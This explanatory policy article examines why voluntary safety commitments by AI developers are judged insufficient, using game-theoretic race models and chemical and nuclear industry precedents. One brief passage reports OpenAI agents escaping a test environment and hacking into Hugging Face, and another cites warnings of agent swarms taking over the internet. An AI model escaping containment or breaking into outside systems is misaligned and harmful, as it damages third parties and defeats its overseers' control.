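# Why voluntary self-regulation by AI developers is considered insufficient, and what enforcement would add

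## What do self-regulation and enforcement mean here?

Under self-regulation, the companies that build AI write their own safety rules, judge their own compliance and face no legal consequence for a breach. Many of the rules that now govern the most capable AI models began this way. From 2023 on, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made promises to governments about testing and security, and published their own policies on what they would do if a model became dangerous. One of the main disputes in AI policy is whether self-regulation is enough. Critics think a company competing with rivals will weaken or drop a promise once keeping it gets expensive, so they want governments to bind developers by law. Defenders reply that good rules are very hard to write for a technology that changes every few months, and that the companies are the ones learning how to write them.

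### From training to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The developer first trains a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, using software that adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. These numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model responds to a user's input. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and looks for what can still go wrong. One way to do this is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make the model fail or do harm. If the developer decides to release the model, it may keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model through a chatbot or a programming interface, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download.

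A model is hard to withdraw once its weights are public. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the case to show how fast a model can spread. It adds that thieves can steal weights before release, and that companies often use a model internally first. A rule that applies only at release may therefore come too late.

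Lawmakers also need to decide which models a rule covers. They usually set a compute threshold, so that the rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of 30 October 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the law firm Crowell & Moring counts a handful of models above 10²⁶ today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Computation is a rough measure of danger, since better data or a cleverer method can produce a more capable model with the same amount.

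### The four parts of enforcement

Enforcement needs four things: a stated duty, a way to detect a breach, a body with authority to act, and a consequence. A case from outside AI safety had all four. Before a presidential primary in New Hampshire, a political consultant used AI to clone President Biden's voice for phone calls that discouraged people from voting. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a 1991 law already prohibited calls with prerecorded voices unless the recipient had consented, so there was a duty. Detection was easy because the calls went out to the public. The Federal Communications Commission had authority over such calls, and it fined the consultant $6 million and the company that carried the calls $1 million.

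A developer that releases a model without testing it is much harder to catch. The model may not have caused harm yet, and perhaps only the company's staff know which tests they skipped. Even when the law clearly requires testing, a regulator may have no evidence that the company failed to do it.

### One duty under five arrangements

An AI developer might have a duty to test, before releasing a model, whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. A government or a company can establish that duty in at least five ways, from the company privately deciding to run the test to the state requiring it for a licence.

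The loosest form of self-regulation is an internal policy. Most frontier developers now have a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, rules out deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks, and an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards. Such a framework sets a duty, but the company can rewrite it. The company also does most of the checking for breaches and decides what follows from them, and no outside body has authority. A framework can allow some outside scrutiny, and Anthropic has a third party review its main procedural commitments every year. Even so, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, conclude that the company sets its own goals, judges its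 own progress and decides what to redact.

In a public pledge, a company makes the same promise to outsiders. In the 2023 commitments, eight voluntary promises made to the White House from July 2023 on, AI companies agreed to red-team major new models for biological and other risks. They also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, which makes breaches a little easier to detect. But no agency gained authority to act on a breach, and the only consequence was damage to a company's reputation. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the Biden White House called the promises "only a first step" and wrote that managing the risk would take new laws and enforcement.

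Mandatory disclosure laws compel developers to provide information. The 2023 order obliged developers to report the results of any red-teaming for biological weapons that they had conducted, but a company that had run no such test had no results to report. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) went further by requiring large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. The state's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for non-compliance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). SB 53 therefore provides a duty, an authority and a consequence, but detection depends on the kind of breach. Anyone can see that a framework is missing from a company's website, but the website doesn't show whether the company ran its biological test properly,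 or at all. The developer also writes the framework, so it has much of the say over how demanding the test is.

Under a mandated standard with audits, a public body decides what the test must cover and an independent outsider checks that the company did it. All four parts are then present and apply to the test itself. Anderljung and colleagues suggest giving the authority powers that financial regulators already have: to demand information, inspect sites, publish the names of offenders, impose fines and, in the worst cases, shut a company out of the market. Illinois has enacted part of this. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers there must hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the state's rules on safety frameworks (law quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine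 in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois audits strengthen detection, but they check compliance with rules about frameworks that developers write for themselves, and the state doesn't prescribe a common biological test.

Under a system of approval before release, the developer submits its test results, a government body examines them, and the model stays off the market until that body grants a licence, as in drug regulation. All four parts are present again, but the developer has to show before release that it met the standard, so the regulator no longer has to discover a breach afterwards. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, and thought in 2023 that it might be too heavy a burden for the risks posed by the models of the time. No US statute requires such a licence for AI models, but the government has used something like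 a stop order, which is a binding instruction not to train, use or release a model, or to withdraw it. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, which the Center for American Progress calls an unprecedented use of those controls. The models had already been released, and no licensing body had ruled on them beforehand.

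### Precise promises and idle rules

People often use "voluntary" as if it meant vague, and "mandatory" as if it meant enforced. Neither follows.

Anthropic's framework once committed the company to repeating its safety evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) that it had finished the latest round three days late. It judged the risk minimal, said the extra time had improved the tests, and then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The reasons may well have been good, and a less candid company would have kept quiet. Still, the same organisation set the deadline, noticed the breach, excused it and changed the rule. The precise deadline made the breach easy to see but gave nobody outside the company any power over what happened next.

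A binding rule can also fail if nobody can check whether developers follow it. Anderljung and colleagues stress that safety standards help only as far as developers comply with them, and a regulator whose staff cannot follow the technical evidence will struggle to tell whether they do. Checks can also start later than the duties. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Throughout 2027, a developer will have legal duties in Illinois but no obligation to let an independent auditor check its compliance.

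### The case for self-regulation

Defenders of self-regulation argue that developers know more about their models than any ministry does. In 2023 even developers lacked a dependable set of tests for dangerous capabilities, so a legislature that wrote a detailed biological test into law that year would have fixed in place a method researchers were still working out. Anderljung and colleagues share this concern, warning that premature rules could entrench poor practice, strengthen established companies against newcomers, and slow safety research. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act as an American precedent. Reviews under that law sometimes take more than four or five years, and they have stalled clean energy projects that would have served its purpose.

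Companies can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic issued eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in roughly the last three months. Illinois, by comparison, allowed almost eighteen months between the governor's signature and the first audit duties. Companies can use this speed to fix a badly designed test, but they can just as easily use it to lighten their obligations. In one revision, in February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Williams and Freund, who write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, disliked that change at first but came round to much of it, because they would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it will not honour.

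The strongest evidence for defenders of self-regulation is that self-regulatory schemes, as Anderljung and colleagues write, "often serve as the foundation for other regulatory approaches". Developers try out a practice, others copy it, standards bodies write it down, and eventually a legislature may require it. European product-safety law has worked partly this way since the 1980s. The law requires a product to be, say, sufficiently robust, and technical standards define what that means. Wildeford writes that airlines likewise adopted safety practices through industry associations long before federal regulators made them compulsory. The same process has begun in AI. After Anthropic published its framework, 11 other companies adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to those documents.

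A voluntary practice can acquire legal weight without a new statute. When a court decides whether a company was negligent, it often considers what comparable companies do. Wildeford argues that if most developers test for biological risks, a developer that skips the test may have that industry practice used against it in a lawsuit. This legal risk is real but uncertain, and it generally takes effect only after somebody has been harmed.

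All this is a good reason to let companies develop practices first, but a weaker reason to leave them alone afterwards. Even if a voluntary practice supplies the wording of a law, the law may still be needed to make slower or more reckless companies follow it. Anderljung and colleagues themselves judged that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models. Contributors to their paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not every contributor endorsed every claim. Wildeford reaches much the same conclusion and worries that AI may not have the decades that aviation had to turn habits into rules.

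### Dates, 2023 to 2026

The first companies made the 2023 commitments in July 2023, and eight more joined on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Anthropic published its safety framework a week later, and Biden signed the 2023 order on 30 October. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, effective 1 January 2026 (the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). On 2 June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, the 2026 order, which called for a framework for developers to give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US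 Government Should Answer*, 2026). The export controls on Anthropic's models came the same month, and the governor of Illinois signed the audit law on 6 July. In early August leading AI companies met officials at the White House, which resulted in a voluntary framework (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). On 29 September 2026 six US companies signed the 2026 Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

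## Why might a safety-minded developer still do too little?

A company can sincerely want to build AI safely and still take more risk than the public would accept. The argument for this has four premises. Other people would bear most of the harm from a serious accident. A careful company can lose business to a faster one. Outsiders cannot see how safe a model is, so they cannot reward the company that made it safer. And a company can drop its own promise when keeping it becomes costly. Economists and AI researchers had worked out most of this before ChatGPT. There is a serious objection to each premise.

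### Harm to other people

A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as the driver. Economists call harm to people who had no part in the sale an externality. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, expect AI to cause a good deal of this harm. They argue that a company will spend too little on preventing harm that doesn't lead to lost sales, fines or damages for the company itself.

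Courts can make a company compensate its victims for some of the harm it causes, but the company cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might therefore spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

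Suppose an AI developer could delay a model to test it further. The delay would cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by half a percentage point. Half a percent of $1 trillion is $5 billion, so the delay is worth five times what it costs. But if the company can lose at most $100 billion, the delay saves it only half a percent of that, or $0.5 billion. A company that looks only at its own finances therefore doesn't delay. The delay would pay for itself only if the company had more than $200 billion to lose, so the problem is worse for a start-up than for a large company.

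An accident would also ruin the company's reputation, but the $100 billion already includes that loss, because a company cannot lose more than everything it has. Reputation does more to prevent the smaller accidents that a company would survive. Fear of ruin may also help. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that people who dislike risk sometimes spend more on care than richer people who could pay for all the harm.

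Shavell finds the problem less pronounced when a company is liable only if it was negligent, because a company that takes proper care then avoids liability. Suppose the delay cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1.5%, and a court would consider skipping it negligent. Skipping the delay exposes the company to an expected loss of $2 billion, while delaying costs $1 billion and removes the liability. The company therefore delays, provided it expects the court to know what proper care would have been.

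Money isn't the only motive, either. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit to examine a bad case, but say they do not find this assumption plausible. In the example, the accident would cost other people $900 billion, so the delay saves them $4.5 billion on average. A company that gave their losses even an eighth of the weight it gives its own would delay. The externality alone therefore explains careless companies better than safety-minded ones. An explanation of why a company that cares would still do too little must also include competition.

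### Losing to a faster rival

A safety-minded developer delays a release to prevent accidents, but the delay may prevent very few if a less careful rival releases a similar model in the meantime. The developer may even decide that rushing is the responsible choice. Askell and colleagues describe how a company could release a system it considers worse than no system at all, because it thinks the rival's would be even worse.

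Profit pushes in the same direction. Suppose, again for illustration, that two companies share a market worth $20 billion in profit. If they move at the same speed, each earns $10 billion. If only one rushes, it earns $16 billion and the careful one earns $4 billion. Each company that rushes also costs both of them $3 billion in expected losses, because an accident anywhere would bring public anger and harsh new rules for the whole industry. The payoffs, in billions of dollars, are then:

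| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 1, B earns 13 |
| A rushes | A earns 13, B earns 1 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $3 billion more by rushing. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn $4 billion each, although they would have earned $10 billion each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies end up worse off even before the public's losses are counted, which the table leaves out.

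The result depends on how much business a company wins by being faster. In the table, rushing moves $6 billion of profit from the slower company to the faster one, and costs the faster one $3 billion. If rushing moved only $2 billion, each company would earn more by being careful, whatever its rival did. Askell and colleagues admit that being first may not benefit an AI company much. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want, and some economists think latecomers often do better.

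Reputation can also change the companies' incentives. Suppose rushing alone costs a company a further $4 billion in lost trust, but neither company incurs this loss when both rush, because neither stands out. A lone rusher then earns $9 billion instead of $13 billion. In Askell and colleagues' approach, each company compares the expected value of its two options, given the probability *p* that its rival is careful. In billions of dollars, being careful is worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and rushing is worth 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Being careful is the better choice if *p* is above three quarters. The two companies can therefore both be careful if they trust each other, but will both rush if they don't.

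The table also assumes that the companies choose only once. Companies that expect to meet again can each threaten to rush in every later round if the other rushes now. Under that threat, with the table's original numbers, a company that rushes gains $3 billion once and loses $6 billion in every later round. Rushing therefore brings no net gain as long as each company thinks every round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. This is a strong objection to the race argument, and Askell and colleagues concede that one-shot games make the outlook seem too gloomy. But the threat works only if each company can tell whether the other rushed. It also weakens if AI progress is so fast that one round might settle the contest.

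*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a decisive contest, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

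Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But lowering safety also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

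These percentages follow from the numbers chosen for the model and aren't predictions about real companies. The model also assumes that cutting safety always speeds up development, that the first AI built determines the whole outcome, and that no customer or regulator can step in. But it shows that a race can be dangerous even when every team would suffer from the disaster, so the race argument doesn't depend on the externality.

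Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival takes more risks. This complicates the case for more disclosure by AI companies, since news of how capable a model is may speed up a race. Evidence of how carefully a company works may still help its rivals trust it.

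### What outsiders cannot see

Customers do pay for reliability. If an AI model keeps breaking a business's software, the business will look for another model, so the developer will want to fix the fault. Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that self-regulation sometimes works for this reason, especially when users can see an improvement and want it.

Customers have much less influence over rare and severe dangers. Someone who uses a model to write code learns within days whether the code works, but may never learn whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Askell and colleagues compare AI models to aviation software, which passengers cannot inspect either. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor method if the first accident is a catastrophe. A company that spends heavily on preventing a catastrophe therefore can't easily prove this to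 customers, and can't charge them more for it.

Developers have incomplete information too. Nobody can try every possible input to a model or fully explain its decisions, so an honest company may overestimate how safe its model is. Outsiders have few ways to check. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* reports that the private sector holds nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and most of the researchers who could evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them.

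Staff are best placed to see what customers can't, and they can protest or leave. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, quit the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown a few days later. This kind of pressure alerts the public to a danger, but it depends on someone being willing to give up a job, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the danger.

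### Promises under pressure

A company can make a promise sincerely and later have a financial reason to break it. Suppose that in January a developer promises to delay any model that fails a safety test. The promise costs nothing yet and earns some goodwill. In June a model fails, a rival is about to release a similar one, and a delay would cost $1 billion. If breaking the promise would cost $300 million in lost trust, the company would save $700 million by breaking it. Closer competition makes the promise more expensive to keep, so the company is least likely to keep it under the competitive pressure it was meant to withstand.

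The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued in 2024 that companies can violate their safety frameworks without serious repercussions. A reader replied that this was too simple. A company that breaks a promise looks hypocritical to its staff and to regulators. It may face lawsuits if it used the promise in its advertising or told its shareholders about it. Large companies also find it hard to dismantle a team and a procedure once they have set them up. These consequences add to the $300 million in the example, and for many promises they will add enough to keep the company to its word. They are a weaker deterrent when a promise is loosely worded. In 2018, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI itself would presumably judge whether a rival fitted that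 description.

Defenders of self-regulation can point to recent cases in which a developer chose to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In August it said it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns, even though no rival had agreed to slow down with it. These decisions are consistent with the theory, which predicts too little care rather than none. The July pause also followed an embarrassing public incident, and companies have less reason to pause for a danger that nobody outside has noticed.

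### The 2026 calls for a slowdown

Employees of the leading AI companies have started to describe the race much as the theorists did. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, they published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a pause, in case the world has to slow AI development, but it does not ask for the pause itself.

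More than 1,200 people signed, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei among them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so the effort did not come only from staff. Still, some signatories seem to have felt exposed, since 267 of 1,134 were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

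On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress and warning that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Amodei also said that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, whatever its rivals did, and Altman made a similar offer.

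Companies in the race from the table would behave much like this. Each would prefer everyone to be careful but would not want to go first, and they would all ask somebody with authority over the whole industry to step in. They might also take unilateral steps that barely slow them down, such as giving evaluators access.

But companies that only wanted to protect their position might say the same things. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps rivals from overtaking it or burdens newcomers. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Musk's support is not wholly independent either, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

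David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would expose their calls as "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. A refusal would be weak evidence of this, because a sincere company in a prisoner's dilemma would also refuse if it expected to lose by going first. If the companies did slow down alone, that would be more informative, since it would suggest that the dilemma was never so severe. OpenAI's pauses that summer are modest evidence of this.

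The rules the companies ask for, and when they began asking, are more informative. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law with mandatory testing and the power to block unsafe models, which could include Anthropic's own. In a January essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei had already written that commercial competition would make it harder to focus on the risks and that "the only solution is legislation". He wrote this eight months before the September calls, which fits badly with Sacks's other suggestion, that those calls were an election-season stunt. The companies may still be acting out of self-interest, because an established company can usually afford compliance better than a small one. The statements are good evidence that people inside the companies believe they have a coordination problem, but weaker evidence of how bad it is.

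AI companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but such an agreement between competitors may look like a cartel. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has no statutory authority and cannot make anyone join, according to Lawfare, and Musk's xAI had not joined.

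China is a harder obstacle, because no American law can bind its developers. Axios reports that the Treasury responded to the calls by saying America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei partly agrees. He thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and that to go further they would need an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. A US law could stop American companies from racing each other, but the race between countries would largely continue.

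### Would a government do better?

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that a government would do better. Zhang, a legal scholar at Berkeley, calls that inference the Nirvana fallacy. The name goes back to a 1969 article by the economist Harold Demsetz. Another economist, Kenneth Arrow, had argued that private companies invest too little in research, so governments or other non-profit bodies should fund it. Demsetz replied that studying companies alone can't show whether a government would do better. Zhang sees the same mistake in proposals for AI licensing and audits, because their supporters describe the companies' profit motive at length but pass over the government's lack of expertise, poor information and slowness.

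Critics of self-regulation therefore have to compare actual companies with actual agencies, and weigh the drawbacks of a rule as well as its benefits. Zhang cites a Chinese regulation on generative AI with so many prohibitions that, in his view, it effectively requires zero risk and pushes chatbots into refusing ordinary questions. In the delay example, suppose a regulator cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones and delays them all, at $1 billion each. If a delay saves $5 billion for a dangerous model and nothing for a harmless one, the policy is worthwhile only if more than one model in five is dangerous.

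Agencies can also drift from their purpose. American broadcasting licences were originally supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer*, the industry gradually weakened those expectations, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

The four premises meet part of this challenge. A government can help with the race even if it understands AI no better than the companies do, because it can bind all the companies in its territory at once. In the table, an expected penalty of more than $3 billion for rushing would make care the better choice for both companies, and neither could impose such a penalty on the other. Hidden information, however, hampers a regulator as much as a customer, so critics still need to explain how an agency would find out which company had rushed.

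One of those critics is Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026) thinks that ensuring AI companies make decisions with the public interest in mind takes more than the industry's own rules. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* more specifically proposes an expert federal agency, with enforceable obligations and remedies for violations. Such an agency would answer part of Zhang's complaint, if the government could hire the experts. So would the lighter role for government in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, where the government oversees safety standards and leaves the detailed practices to others.

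Zhang's test also applies to defenders of self-regulation, since a list of government failures doesn't show that companies do better on their own. Drug companies offer a real comparison because, like AI developers, they profit from reaching the market first. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, and think the most plausible answer is that established industries already pay more of the cost of their failures, through regulation, self-regulation, lawsuits and pressure from customers.

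## When has self-regulation worked in other industries?

Other industries have regulated themselves for long enough that researchers can measure the results. Critics of AI companies often appeal to this history. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin (2023), a policy executive at the software company Mozilla, wrote that technology companies had spent decades ignoring their own rules, but gave no figures. The chemical and nuclear power industries offer better evidence, and self-regulation worked out very differently in each.

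### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most Americans didn't distinguish one from another. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all the association's members had to adopt.

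The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The pollution code told companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a dangerous solvent or using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and a decade later the association had not expelled any company for ignoring them.

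King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of the programme cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used a federal database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's releases from its size and line of business, and called a facility dirty if it released more than predicted.

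Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, and they tend to improve faster with or without a programme because they usually have easy improvements left to make. This makes a simple comparison misleading. In the raw figures, members and non-members improved at almost the same pace. But when King and Lenox compared members with non-members that were equally dirty and similar in other ways, the members improved more slowly. The gap was statistically significant but small, at about a ninth of the typical variation (standard deviation) in companies' yearly progress.

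Members might still have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture, so King and Lenox ran a second test that in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this test was unlikely to detect an effect in either direction. The study is good evidence that members gained no lead over non-members, but weak evidence that the programme made them worse.

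The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, but members' rose by only about 2. The programme may have shifted public pressure from members to non-members. A more favourable explanation is that its benefits spread, since members were supposed to help train their suppliers and customers under its codes. King and Lenox admit that members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

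They argue that dirty companies joined because membership works like insurance. After an accident, a member can point to the codes as proof that it followed accepted practice, and this protection is most valuable to the companies most likely to have accidents.

By 2002 the industry had responded to criticism by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. A self-regulatory programme can therefore improve, but this one needed outside researchers, who could do their work only because a law had forced factories to report their pollution publicly.

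### Nuclear operators and INPO

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside strict government standards. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of what followed, the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it a surprising success. Before the accident, Rees wrote, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself", but afterwards the utilities knew that one badly run plant could bring down the whole industry.

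In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected all 66 US nuclear sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third of each team were engineers borrowed from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on site, watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and looked at everything from maintenance to management. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

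INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. This kept executives' attention on their reactors. The chairman of one large utility told Claims Journal (*Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010) that he was always clear about what was going on at his two nuclear units, but less clear about two of his coal units.

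The industry's mutual insurer also sees the grades and charges the best sites lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would risk losing its insurance.

INPO's best-known case is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sterner letters, but the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

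Safety at nuclear plants has improved a great deal since 1979. Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011) found that the average radiation dose among exposed workers had fallen by more than 90%. Emergency reactor shutdowns also became much rarer. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every US nuclear utility belonged to it, which leaves researchers no non-members to compare, and the NRC was tightening its own supervision over the same period.

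INPO also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO started special inspections for this kind of corrosion the following year. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently, and questions whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it. Outsiders can't easily tell, because INPO keeps its grades secret. INPO says that without this secrecy, plant staff would not speak frankly to inspectors.

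People disagree about why INPO works. Claims Journal credits the chief executives and their private peer review, and plays down federal authority and penalties. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, put more weight on the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peach Bottom partly supports both views. INPO found the problems and helped remove the managers, but more than two years of its pressure had not been enough without the NRC's order. INPO now accepts a duty to make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a utility fails to report, according to its section of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It can also suspend an unresponsive member after a graduated series of steps.

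### When individual companies keep their promises

Individual companies also promise to police themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages this by reducing penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) investigated which companies followed through, using data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

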